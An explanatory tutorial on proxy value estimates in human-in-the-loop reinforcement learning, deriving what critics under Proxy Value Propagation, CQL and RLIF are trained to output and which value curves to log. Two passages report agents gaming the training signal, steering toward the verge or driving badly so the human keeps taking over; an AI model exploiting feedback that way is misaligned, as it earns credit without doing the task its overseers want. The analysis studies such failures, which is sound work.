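# Proxy value estimates in human-in-the-loop training and whether they track agent quality

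## Human-in-the-loop training and the values it produces

In human-in-the-loop training, a person watches a software agent or robot act and takes control when it errs. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Ordinarily, a programmer defines a score for the agent to maximise. In human-in-the-loop training, the person's corrections supplement or replace that score, which helps in tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula.

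Many of these systems turn the corrections into a *value function*, a neural network that predicts how well things will go if the agent takes a given action in a given situation. The agent learns to choose the actions with the highest predicted values. A value learned from human takeovers, or from any other stand-in for the goal, is a *proxy value*. Developers plot proxy values during training. A rising curve suggests that the agent is improving, but the curve can also rise for other reasons.

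Proxy Value Propagation is one such method. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) tested it with human supervisors on driving tasks and a grid puzzle. In the task used as an example here, a car in the driving simulator MetaDrive has to get through heavy traffic to a destination. A supervisor sits at the screen with a steering wheel, gamepad or keyboard and can take over at the press of a button.

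### States, actions and values

MetaDrive advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a list of numbers that includes the car's speed, its heading, its distance from the edges of the road and the way to the destination. The agent responds with an *action*, two numbers that set the steering and the acceleration or braking. The *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule for choosing an action given the state.

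A *reward* is a number that scores a single step. MetaDrive comes with a reward that pays for metres travelled along the route and for speed, adds 10 when the car reaches its destination and subtracts 5 when it drives off the road. The *return* from a step is the sum of all rewards from there to the end of the drive, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

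Peng and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so at ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its full value. If we count only the two closing rewards, a car that will reach its destination in 50 steps has a return of 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.05, and one that will run off the road in 50 steps has a return of about −3.03.

Nobody knows the return in advance, so the agent needs a prediction of it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of the *Q-value* (or action value): the expected discounted reward when an agent takes a given action in a given state and then follows a given policy. It is easy to overlook that the value depends on this later policy. Suppose the car enters a bend slightly too fast and brakes gently. The Q-value of braking gently in that state may be near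 6 if a competent driver handles every later step, but near −3 if a beginner does.

Systems of this kind usually train two networks together. The *critic* is the value function, which takes a state and an action and outputs an estimated Q-value. The *actor* is the policy, and training pushes it towards the actions with the highest estimated Q-values.

### One update by hand

The obvious way to train a critic is to wait until the drive ends, add up the return and correct the prediction. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, single out as the idea most central to the field, does not wait. It corrects each prediction after one step, using the prediction made at the next step. In the notation of their chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, adapted to Q-values, the rule is

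new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × next value − old value)

where α is a small step size. The reward plus the discounted next value is the *target*, and the quantity in brackets is the *TD error*.

Suppose the critic gives the car's current action a value of 6.00. A tenth of a second later, the reward is 0 and the critic gives the agent's next action in the new state a value of 7.00. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 7.00 = 6.93, so the TD error is 0.93. With α = 0.1, the value rises to 6.093.

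Now suppose the car leaves the road two seconds later. The return from that first step was −5 × 0.99²⁰, or about −4.09, so the update moved the value further from the truth. This happened because the next prediction was also wrong. The correction starts at the last step, where there is no next value and the target is −5. Later updates carry that −5 backwards, one step at a time, to the states that led there. Until they have done so, the critic's outputs can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the car. Facts about the task enter the calculation only through rewards. Proxy Value Propagation leaves the reward out of the update and takes its fixed values from takeovers instead.

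In practice, a critic is a neural network rather than a table with a separate entry for each state, so updating its weights changes the values of many similar states and actions at once. This lets the critic rate situations it has never encountered, but it also causes problems, since TD updates can diverge when the value function is a nonlinear network (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, 2026).

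Each update uses a random batch of past steps from a store called the *replay buffer*. OpenAI's teaching guide *Spinning Up* explains that Q-learning methods can learn from data collected at any point in training, however the agent was choosing its actions then. They can therefore also learn from steps during which a person was driving.

### The training loop

With the person added, one step of training in Proxy Value Propagation runs as follows.

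1. The actor receives the state and proposes an action, the *agent action*.
2. The supervisor either lets the car carry on or holds down the button and drives. The second case is a *takeover* (or intervention), and what the supervisor does with the controls is the *human action*.
3. The simulator applies the human action during a takeover and the agent action otherwise, then produces the next state.
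4. The program stores the step. Steps the agent drove go into a "novice" buffer. Steps under takeover go into a "human" buffer, which keeps both actions, although only the human one moved the car.
5. The program draws a batch, half from each buffer, and updates the critic and the actor.

The last step uses an even split because takeovers become rare as the agent improves, and a batch drawn at random from all the data would contain hardly any. Peng and colleagues describe agents that failed to pull away at the start of a drive, even after a person had shown them several times, because the agent data far outweighed those few seconds of demonstration. In CARLA, another driving simulator, removing the even split cut the share of successful test drives from 0.73 to 0.33.

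Supervisors had fairly loose instructions to drive the first one or two episodes entirely themselves, then let the agent drive and step in when they saw danger, a broken traffic rule or anything they would not have done. In the driving tasks, the screen did not show the agent's intended action because there was no time to read it. The supervisor reacted to the car's movement, and the program paired that reaction with an intended action the supervisor had not seen.

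The *takeover rate* is the share of training steps under human control. Across 40,000 steps in MetaDrive, a little more than an hour of driving, it was 37 per cent with the keyboard, 26 per cent with the wheel and 19 per cent with the gamepad.

### Data from two drivers

The record of such a session is the record of a team. Write I = 1 for a state in which the supervisor takes over and I = 0 for one in which they do not. The policy that actually drove the car, the *behaviour policy*, is then

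behaviour policy = (1 − I) × agent's policy + I × human's policy

Mixing human and agent control affects the states in the buffer as much as the actions. When the agent lets the car drift towards the verge, the human steers it back into the lane, so the buffer holds many recoveries and few of the crashes that the agent would have had alone. At a takeover, the stored next state follows from the human's action, and nobody knows where the agent's action would have led. Peng and colleagues point out that replaying the agent's action to find out is not feasible in the real world, since the person overrode it because it looked dangerous or wrong.

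Takeovers also sample the agent's mistakes unevenly. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. It scored the robot's progress with a separately trained reference value function and found that people tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than after a single bad action. Their corrections were often worse than what a well-trained policy would have done in the same state. The buffer therefore reflects the supervisor's patience and skill as well as the agent's errors, and its contents change with the takeover rate.

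### How the method developed

Early systems learned from a person's approval and involved no takeovers. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) proposed TAMER, a framework in which a trainer signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict the signal and picks the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that such signals depend on what the agent did before. They had online workers train a virtual dog, scoring its moves from −50 to 50. The same move received an average score of 9.8 from people who had earlier seen the dog perform badly and −18.3 from people who had already seen it perform that well. Human approval can therefore fall while the agent's performance stays the same. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current policy to account for this.

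Takeovers came from imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert. An older method, DAgger, chose at random at every step, with weighted odds, whether the expert or the learner had control, which is unpleasant for a human driver. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) let the human decide when to take the wheel and when to hand it back, and trained the agent to copy the recoveries. It has no value function and discards the steps the agent drove. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) kept the agent's steps and learned a proxy value from the takeovers, without any reward from the environment. A year later, the same group introduced Proxy Value Propagation, which added bounded values and the two-buffer scheme.

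Robotics has since adopted both human corrections and proxy values. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL, a widely used robot-learning system, adds human corrections to both its demonstration buffer and its online buffer. *UniIntervene* (2026), the predecessor of *UniIntervene++*, first trains a proxy value function and freezes it, then uses its scores to train a module that takes over from the robot automatically, with a human as backup.

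### Why developers watch the values

Training already computes value estimates at every update, so logging them takes little extra compute, and they are available from the first minutes of a run. They can also help reveal bugs. Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, warns that broken reinforcement-learning code almost always fails silently, meaning the program runs but the agent never learns. He recommends logging the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of the value estimates, along with rewards and episode lengths, and occasionally watching videos of the agent. A reward-free method has no reward curve to log, so monitoring depends more on the value estimates.

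Tests take much more work. Someone has to save a *checkpoint* (a copy of the networks at one moment of training), switch off the human's help and let the agent drive many episodes, some of which may end in a crash. This takes time in a simulator, and on a road it also requires a safety driver. Kelly and colleagues kept a safety driver in their test car throughout, used simulated obstacles instead of real ones, and ran some evaluations entirely in simulation because they would have been too slow or too dangerous on the vehicle.

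Yet the test measures what the developer wants to know, which is *agent quality*, meaning here how well the agent performs when it acts alone. The main measure of agent quality is the *autonomous success rate*, the share of test episodes the agent completes with no human help. Performance with a supervisor present can be a poor guide to it. When Peng and colleagues ran HG-DAgger in MetaDrive with a keyboard, the human and the agent together had 56 crashes in 51,000 training steps, a good record compared with the thousands that ordinary reinforcement learning had over a million steps. But the human had driven 76 per cent of the time. When the agent drove alone, it reached its destination in 4.5 per cent of test episodes and crashed about twice per episode.

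A value function can also hide how well the agent performs on its own. Even with a true reward, Q-learning optimises performance only indirectly, by making the critic's predictions consistent with one another, according to OpenAI's guide. A proxy value is learned from human corrections instead of a reward, using driving data in which the human and the agent share control. Li and colleagues concluded that their proxy value described the mixed human-agent policy rather than the agent's own, and that an agent trained on it alone would fail once the human left. Such an agent could learn to steer for the edge of the road, because a person would then take over and drive well. They added a penalty for causing takeovers to prevent this. A developer with a rising value curve and no test results does not know how much of the rise would remain without the human.

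## Work out what the value network is trained to output

To interpret a value curve, a developer has to know what the critic is trained to output. With a reward, the critic is trained to output the expected return. Proxy Value Propagation has no reward, so the developer has to work out the critic's intended output from the *loss*, the measure of error that each update reduces.

### The loss

One part of the loss applies only to steps under takeover, for which the program has both actions on record. Peng and colleagues label the human action +1 and the agent action −1, and penalise the critic by its squared distance from those labels:

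label loss = (Q(s, human action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent action) + 1)²

Here Q(s, a) is the critic's output for action a in state s. The other part is TD learning with the reward deleted, and it applies to every step in both buffers:

TD loss = (Q(s, a) − γ × Q(s′, a′))²

In this formula, a is the action that moved the car, s′ is the next state and a′ is the highest-valued action there. TD3, the standard algorithm that Proxy Value Propagation extends for driving, uses the action the actor proposes in s′ as a′, because a program cannot try every combination of steering and acceleration. It takes the next value from a *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly to keep the targets steady. In MetaDrive, the copy closes 0.5 per cent of its gap to the critic at each update, so it needs about 140 updates, or 14 seconds of driving, to get halfway to a new value. Some of the movement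 in an early value curve comes only from labels spreading from state to state.

The spreading affects how well the agent drives. When Peng and colleagues removed the TD part in the MetaDrive experiment with keyboard control, the share of successful test drives fell from 0.86 to 0.22. They don't report the variation across repeated runs for the version without it, but the gap is large.

A label sets the value of an action directly, so it needs no next state. A reward enters the TD update together with the next state, and an overridden action has no next state on record. A reward scheme could therefore give +1 for human actions but not −1 for overridden ones. Peng and colleagues tried such a reward in a preliminary experiment and found that the agent learned nothing, however much help it got. The agent could collect reward by driving badly enough to keep the human at the wheel.

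### The targets in numbers

The numbers below are derived algebraically from the loss, not measured. They assume a critic that fits its targets exactly and stores a separate value for each state-action pair, so a real network's outputs only approximate them.

An overridden agent action has a single target, −1. A human action has two, the label +1 and the TD target γm, where m is the value of the actor's choice in the next state. If both count equally, the error is smallest halfway between them:

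Q(s, human action) = (1 + γm) / 2

With γ = 0.99, this gives 0.95 when m = 0.9 and 0.5 when m = 0. Early in training, the actor may still propose in the next state the same kind of action that the human is overriding. Then m is near −1, and the value of the human action settles near 0 despite its +1 label. That value rises later as the actor learns to continue the way the human did, even though the human's driving has not changed. In a long takeover with a well-trained actor, the value settles at 1/(2 − γ), or about 0.99.

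Weighting the label and the TD target equally is an assumption. The published formula averages the label loss over the human buffer and the TD loss over both buffers. If a program does this with a batch drawn half from each buffer, the label on a human step counts twice as much as its TD target, and the value becomes (2 + γm)/3. For m = 0 that is 0.67 instead of 0.5, so two programs that follow the same paper can log different values for the same behaviour.

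Steps that the agent drove carry no label. Their only target is γ times the next value, so the value shrinks by 1 per cent with every step back from a labelled one. The value is 0.90 ten steps before a human action worth 1, 0.61 fifty steps before, and about 0.37 a hundred steps before. A hundred steps take ten seconds in MetaDrive but only 3.3 seconds in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, another test environment, which runs at 30 steps a second.

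Labels can also cancel out when the agent agrees with the human, which lowers the action's value. If the supervisor keeps steering after the danger has passed and the agent proposes exactly what the supervisor does, the same action receives both +1 and −1. Together with the TD target, these labels bring its value to γm/3, which is 0.30 for m = 0.9. A human action that the agent had not proposed would have a value of 0.95.

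Inconsistent human control has a similar effect. metadriverse, the group behind the method, advises in its code notes that people training agents on MiniGrid, a grid puzzle, behave the same way every time, for example by always going round a room anticlockwise until they reach the door. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells and has no memory. If the human turns left on one visit and right on the next, in what looks to the agent like the same state, turning left can get +1 the first time and −1 the second.

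### One drive from start to finish

Suppose the agent lets the car drift towards the verge for three seconds. The supervisor takes over for two seconds and steers back into the lane, and the agent then drives for twenty seconds to the destination without help. Suppose also that the actor has since learned to copy the human's recovery, that it otherwise drives as before, and that the last step of the drive has a target of 0. Working backwards from the end gives these values:

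| Moment in the drive | Exact proxy value |
|---|---|
| Agent's action 30 steps before the takeover, as the drift begins | 0.73 |
| Agent's action on the last step before the takeover, close to the verge | 0.98 |
| Human action on the first step of the takeover | 0.99 |
| Overridden agent action on that same step | −1 |
| Human action on the last step of the takeover | 0.50 |
| Agent's action on any step of the faultless drive to the destination | 0 |

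The final twenty seconds contain no label, so the 0 at the end propagates back through them. The last human action is worth (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the one before it 0.75, the one before that 0.875, and so on up to 0.99. The drift inherits this high value because it led to where the human drove well. The value therefore rises as the car approaches the verge and is lowest while the car drives properly. A high value can mean that a state is near a past takeover, although a developer would like it to mean that the agent is likely to succeed.

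A real critic's values will be less misleading than this, because the opening episodes under full human control also put +1 labels on ordinary driving, and the network generalises those labels to similar states. After that, most takeovers happen near accidents or when the agent is doing badly, as Peng and colleagues note, so the new +1 labels are concentrated there. The method still produces good drivers, with 81 to 92 per cent of test drives successful, depending on the control device. The critic's values must therefore be useful for training the actor, probably mostly because they compare actions in the same state.

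### Comparing actions within one state

Raising the values of all actions in a state by 0.5 would not change the actor's choice there. The labels directly constrain the *value margin*, which is the value of the human action minus the value of the agent action in the same state. In an exact fit, the margin at a recorded takeover is (1 + γm)/2 + 1, which lies between about 1.0 and 2.0. It means the supervisor preferred the human action to the agent action. An average over states is harder to interpret because it mixes this preference with the distance to past takeovers.

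The margin also has limits. If the critic has fitted its labels, the margin is positive at every recorded takeover, whether or not the actor has learned to act on them. A two-second takeover labels all twenty of the agent's proposals −1, including harmless ones. Away from takeovers there are no labels to compare, so the ranking depends on the values of the states that each action leads to, and the drift towards the verge can outrank staying in the lane.

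The scale of the values is also arbitrary. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with the same critic loss, but wrote the labels as +B and −B and then set B to 1. Without a reward in the loss, doubling B would double every exact value and leave the ranking of actions unchanged, so a value of 0.8 can't be read as a percentage. B does affect behaviour in their version, because the actor is also trained to copy human actions directly and a larger B gives the critic more weight relative to the copying. The robot can also improve through copying while the critic's values stay the same.

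### How an episode ends

The published loss has no term for the end of an episode, so the code decides what happens there. Peng and colleagues wrote most of theirs with Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The library's version of TD3 computes the target as

target = reward + (1 − done) × γ × next value

where *done* is 1 on the last step of an episode and 0 before it. On the last step, only the reward remains. With the reward set to 0, the target is 0 for every kind of ending. A MetaDrive episode can end with the car at its destination or off the road. In Grand Theft Auto V it can end with an arrival, a crash that lasts more than five frames, or a timeout. MetaDrive's own reward separates its two endings by 15 points. If Proxy Value Propagation keeps the library's line and only removes the reward, the critic's targets do not separate them at all,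 and success and failure can differ in value only through takeovers that happened nearby.

A developer can check this in a few minutes by finding the line in the critic's update that computes the target. If that line omits the *done* factor, the last target comes from whatever state the program stored after the episode ended, which has no clear meaning. A developer who wants crashes to show up in the values has to add a separate signal for them.

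### The link to Conservative Q-Learning

Multiplying out the two squares of the label loss gives

Q(s, human)² + Q(s, agent)² + 2 + 2 × (Q(s, agent) − Q(s, human))

Peng and colleagues point out that the last term is the objective of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. Critics trained on such data tend to overrate actions that the data do not contain. CQL adds a term that pushes values down for sampled actions and up for actions in the data, according to the documentation of DI-engine, another software library. In Proxy Value Propagation, the term pushes the value down for the overridden agent action and up for the human action. The two squares add a penalty on large values.

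The squares make the push on each action's value shrink to zero as the value reaches its label. Without them, each update lowers the value of the agent action by the same amount, whether it is at −1 or −1,000, and no TD target counters this because the car never executed that action. The human action does have a TD target, and with equal weights its value settles at 1 + γm, the same target that a reward of +1 for each human step would produce. In an endless stretch of human driving, this adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, compared with 0.99 under the full loss.

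In CARLA, replacing the full loss with the CQL term alone cut the success rate from 0.73 to 0.27, and the recorded values grew much larger. Peng and colleagues explain that an unbounded critic keeps reinforcing extreme human actions, such as a gamepad stick pushed to its limit, and the actor quickly learns them. An older method by Li and colleagues, which uses a CQL loss without the squared penalty, fits this explanation. It completed 36 per cent of MetaDrive test drives after training with a steering wheel and none after training with a gamepad. That method also differs in its buffers and in how random its policy is, so the CARLA test is the better evidence.

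The bound becomes a problem when a program adds the environment's reward back in. If a human action brings the car to its destination and earns MetaDrive's +10, the label is 1 and the TD target is 10. The value settles midway between them at 5.5, which is neither a preference nor a return. Adding the environment's reward lowered the success rate from 0.86 to 0.76 in MetaDrive and from 0.73 to 0.47 in CARLA. Peng and colleagues suspect that the reward did not match what people wanted.

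Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, blame the preset bound instead. They tried the ±1 loss on Atari games with and without rewards. In Boxing, with the larger of two sets of labels, adding rewards raised the average score from 8 to 13, while in Ms. Pac-Man it lowered the score from 1,686 to 920. Their own method scored 62 in Boxing and 3,188 in Ms. Pac-Man. It uses a *margin loss*, which only requires the corrected action's value to exceed every other action's by a set amount, so the overall level of the values can follow the rewards. The comparison is not quite fair to Proxy Value Propagation, because the labeller corrected at most 1 per cent of the steps, and only after the agent had played them. The corrected action was never executed in the game, so the TD target belonged to the agent's action. But in either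 setting, a fixed label conflicts arithmetically with a return that can vary freely.

### Critics trained on success

Many tasks have an obvious sparse reward of +1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent can't learn from this reward until it first reaches the goal. Peng and colleagues used a sparse reward in MiniGrid to train their comparison method, DQN, a standard form of Q-learning. DQN failed the two-room puzzle, where the agent must find and open a door to reach the goal.

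Once successes do occur, the critic's target has a definite meaning. If success comes k steps from now, the return is γᵏ. Over many attempts the value is therefore

value = chance of success × average of γᵏ over the successful attempts

The value therefore depends on both how reliably and how quickly the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds in 100 steps has a value of 0.37 at the start of an episode, and so does one that succeeds half the time but needs only 31 steps. A rise from 0.37 to 0.61 can mean that a reliable agent has cut its time from 100 steps to 50, with no change in its success rate. Even for an agent that always succeeds, the value averages 0.63 over the steps of a 100-step episode and 0.43 over those of a 200-step episode. The value would equal the probability of success only if γ were 1.

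The discount is easy to correct for if the developer logs episode lengths with the values. Crashes and arrivals also have different targets, which is the main advantage over the reward-free loss.

### Critics trained on takeovers

A program can also treat the takeover as the bad event. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the step that led to a takeover and 0 to all other steps, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning. It does not assume that the human's correction was good. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. Proxy Value Propagation would label that braking +1, but copying it would be a poor lesson because the car should have avoided the situation in the first place.

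The value is now the negative of the discounted number of future takeovers. In the drive with the drift, the last step before the takeover is worth −1 and the step 30 before it is worth about −0.75, while the faultless drive to the destination is worth 0. Proxy Value Propagation gives the reverse order from the same recording. If an agent needs help every 100 steps indefinitely, its value falls from −0.58 just after a takeover to −1.58 just before the next.

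A higher value means fewer takeovers, but whether it also means better driving depends on the supervisor. In simulation, Luo and colleagues modelled a supervisor who uses a reference value function to compare the agent's action with their own. If their own action is better by more than a threshold, they take over with a probability of, for example, 0.95. Otherwise they take over with a probability of 0.05. This supervisor would take over from even a perfect agent on one step in twenty, so the agent's value in an endless task would be about −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5. A lower threshold would reduce an imperfect agent's value further, even if the agent stayed the same.

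The timing of the takeovers is informative, though. On a task in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen, agents averaged 78 points with the modelled supervisor and 35 with randomly timed takeovers, on a scale where the reference expert scores 100. After about 20 minutes with a person supervising, a real robot arm trained with the method could fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

When takeovers are equally likely at every step, the expected penalty is the same for every action, so the exact values contain no information about how well the agent moves. Yet on a simulated walking task with the strongest expert, the agent scored 107 with random takeovers, almost the same as the 109 it scored with informative ones. It presumably learned from the expert's own steps and the starting data in the buffer. With the weakest expert, the agent scored 19 with random takeovers and 103 with informative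 ones.

In their theoretical analysis, Luo and colleagues use a shifted reward of 1 for every step without a takeover and 0 otherwise. In an endless task, the shift adds the same constant to every value and changes nothing else. In a task that ends, the value also depends on how many steps remain. A perfect agent's value is then 63 with 100 steps to go and 1 on the last step, so it falls as the agent nears the goal. Neither form of the reward has a term for success or failure, so an agent that crashes before the supervisor can react avoids the takeover penalty, just as one that arrives safely does.

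Whether a high value indicates a good agent also depends on how the value is defined. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the Q-value is high when the agent deviates from the expert and falls as the agent becomes proficient. The table below gives the exact values for the targets derived above, with γ = 0.99 and equal weights.

| Target | Range | What a high value means | What a perfect agent would show |
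|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation: labels of +1 and −1, no reward | −1 to 1 | The action resembles a human correction, or leads soon to a state where a human took over | No fixed level; up to 0.99 near old takeovers, 0 far from them |
| The same with only the CQL term | Up to 100 for human actions; no lower limit for agent actions | As above, with more credit for long stretches of human driving | No fixed level |
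| Sparse reward: +1 for success | 0 to 1 | Success is likely, or near, or both | 0.37 with 100 steps to go, rising to 1 on the last step |
| RLIF: −1 for the step that led to a takeover | −100 to 0 | Takeovers are rare or far off | 0, or about −5 if the supervisor also steps in on 5 per cent of good steps |
| RLIF, shifted: 1 for each step without a takeover | 0 to 100 | Many steps without a takeover lie ahead | 100 in an endless task; in a task with an end, 63 with 100 steps to go and 1 on the last step |

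## Choose which value curves to log and how to read them

In the figure "Evolution of proxy values", Peng and colleagues plotted proxy values over training under the full loss of Proxy Value Propagation and under its Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) term alone. For each loss, one curve shows the value of the executed actions, meaning those that moved the car, and another shows the value of the agent actions. Peng and colleagues observed that the full loss gave smooth, bounded values with a clear margin between the two curves. With the CQL term alone, the values were much larger and the two curves were hard to tell apart.

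The driving results favour the same method. In CARLA tests, the agent trained with the full loss completed 73 per cent of its drives and covered 92 per cent of the route on average. The agent trained with CQL managed 27 and 62 per cent, even though the supervisor had driven for longer with it (8,000 steps against 6,600). However, there is only weak evidence that bounded curves with a clear margin indicate a good driver.

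### What the comparison supports

Peng and colleagues give a standard deviation wherever they repeated an experiment. In CARLA, they give one of 0.08 for the full method's success rate but none for the CQL version's, which presumably comes from a single run. The gap between the two success rates is nearly six times the full method's standard deviation, so it probably isn't due to chance, although how much the CQL version would vary from run to run is unknown.

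The bigger problem is that the figure covers only two methods, so any difference between them will correlate with success. The CQL agent also received more human help, but that doesn't mean human help makes agents drive badly. The figure also can't show whether an agent drove better when its values looked better, because each success rate comes from the best checkpoint of a run, while the curves cover the whole run.

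The difference in scale may explain some of the visual contrast. A margin of 1.5 fills three quarters of an axis from −1 to 1 but would be almost invisible on an axis from −100 to 100, even though the critic would still rank the human action first. The CQL curves could also be close together because the agent copied the human. It quickly picked up the human's extreme actions, and when the agent and the human choose the same action, both get the same value.

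Other versions of the method are better evidence on whether bounded values are enough. Removing the even split cut the CARLA success rate to 33 per cent, and so did discarding the steps that the agent had driven. Both versions kept the +1 and −1 labels, so their exact values had the same bounds as those of the full method, but they drove little better than the CQL version. These results also appear to come from single runs.

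The same group's MetaDrive experiments allow a wider comparison. The agents trained on 50 scenes and were tested without human help on 50 others. Behavioural cloning copies recorded human drives, IWR is an imitation method that gives extra weight to takeovers, and TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that used the simulator's reward. The human-in-the-loop rows are for keyboard control.

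| Method | Training steps | Human steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | none | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | none | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Behavioural cloning | none | 30,000 | none | 2.17 | 7% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 1.46 | 47% |
| Older proxy-value method by Li and colleagues | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
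| Proxy Value Propagation without TD learning | 40,500 | 13,500 | 70 | 1.28 | 22% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
| Human driver | none | 30,000 | 39 | 0.39 | 97% |

Proxy Value Propagation completed more test drives than TD3 with a twenty-fifth of the training steps, though it crashed about twice as often per drive. The run without TD learning is the most useful row for reading value curves. With only the labels left in the loss, an exact fit gives every human action a value of 1 and every overridden agent action a value of −1. The margin is then 2.0, the widest the labels allow, yet the agent drove badly. This margin is derived from the loss rather than measured, but it shows why a wide margin at takeovers is not enough to show that an agent drives well. Peng and colleagues credit TD learning with generalising human preferences across states in their later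 work on mobile robots, which learned navigation and person-following in 15 minutes.

An agent can also drive well without a value function. IWR has none and completed 60 per cent of its CARLA test drives, more than twice as many as the CQL version. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a newer method, from the group behind Proxy Value Propagation, that also has no value function and so no proxy value curve to watch. The method shows the supervisor the agent's predicted path and assumes that a correction would also apply at the next few predicted states. It then trains the policy directly on the resulting preferences. In three environments, the agent learned faster than with Proxy Value Propagation, as measured by success in held-out tests without a human.

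### Numbers to log

Value curves are still useful for finding faults and for deciding when to run a test, provided the developer logs more than one average. Five quantities cover most needs:

- the value of the human action at each takeover
- the value of the agent action in the same state, both for the action the agent proposed at the time and for the action the actor would propose now
- the margin, calculated state by state, and the share of states in which it is positive
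- the spread, for example the 10th and 90th percentiles
- the maximum

The buffer keeps the agent action that the supervisor overrode, with its label fixed at −1 for the rest of training, but the current actor may propose a different action in the same state. The *stored margin* compares the human action with the overridden one and tests whether the critic still assigns the human action a higher value. The *current margin* compares the human action with the current actor's action, so it also depends on what the actor has learned.

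A program should calculate both margins only at takeovers. On steps that the agent drove, the executed action and the stored agent action are the same, so their margin is zero. If the stored margin is 1.9 at takeovers, the average over all steps is 0.70 at a takeover rate of 37 per cent and 0.095 at a rate of 5 per cent. The two curves then converge only because the supervisor steps in less often. Averaging over evenly split batches avoids this, but always gives half the margin at takeovers.

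Long takeovers cause a similar distortion. In MetaDrive, a five-second takeover provides fifty pairs of actions, while a half-second takeover provides only five. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, store only the first step of each takeover to avoid redundant pairs from a single event. They then measure how far the critic's value for the agent's action exceeds its value for the human's, with a minimum of zero, and use this difference to lower the value targets of the faulty steps before the takeover. A developer can log the same number without changing the training.

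The share of positive margins is less sensitive to outliers than the average margin. Suppose the human action is ahead by 0.1 in nine states and behind by 2.9 in a tenth state. The average margin is −0.2, although the critic agrees with the supervisor in nine of the ten states. The share also does not depend on the scale of the values, so it allows a fairer comparison between bounded and unbounded losses. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, recommend tracking a similar measure. Their actor imitates either its own current action or the one in the buffer, whichever has the higher value. They propose recording how often the actor's own action has the higher value, separately for human and autonomous data. They have only planned this analysis and report no results, so it is not yet known how well this frequency tracks performance.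 They also warn that early value estimates are noisy, and average several critics to reduce the noise.

The spread and maximum show differences between values that the mean does not. A mean human-action value of 0.5 can come from a critic that rates every human action at 0.5, or from one that rates half of them at 1 and half at 0. The actor is trained to favour actions with high values, so a few overestimates can change its behaviour before they noticeably change the mean. If 999 states have a value of 0.5 and one has a value of 20, the mean is only about 0.52. Under the full loss of Proxy Value Propagation, exact values never exceed 1, so a maximum well above 1 needs an explanation straight away.

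Some programs have two critics. Liu and colleagues, for example, use the lower of the two outputs in their targets. A developer can plot either critic's output or the lower of the two, but has to plot the same one throughout, because switching can shift the curve even when the networks haven't changed.

### Keep a fixed set of states

The states in a training batch change throughout a run, and this alone can move every average. Suppose half the states in a sample have a value of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The mean is 0.50. Later, the high-valued states make up only 10 per cent of the sample:

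0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The mean has dropped from 0.50 to 0.18 and the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.24, with the network unchanged. The maximum is still 0.9.

Such a shift is likely in successful training. As the agent improves, its buffer fills with faultless driving far from any takeover, where the exact values under Proxy Value Propagation are near 0. The even split keeps human steps at half of each batch but doesn't control the mix within the agent's half, so the average value can fall because the agent is driving better.

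The mean can fall while every value rises. If, during the same shift, the high values go from 0.9 to 0.95 and the low ones from 0.1 to 0.2, the new mean is 0.275. The changed mix lowers the mean by 0.32, and the increases in value raise it by only 0.095. A developer who sees only the batch mean would conclude that the values had fallen.

The remedy is to save a set of states with their actions and score the same set at every checkpoint. Any change in the values of those actions then comes from the critic. This also removes sampling noise. A MetaDrive batch has 100 steps, 50 of them from the human buffer. If the values of human actions have a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean of 50 varies by about 0.6/√50, or 0.085, from batch to batch. A change of 0.1 in a batch curve could therefore be sampling noise, but on the fixed set it reflects a change in the critic.

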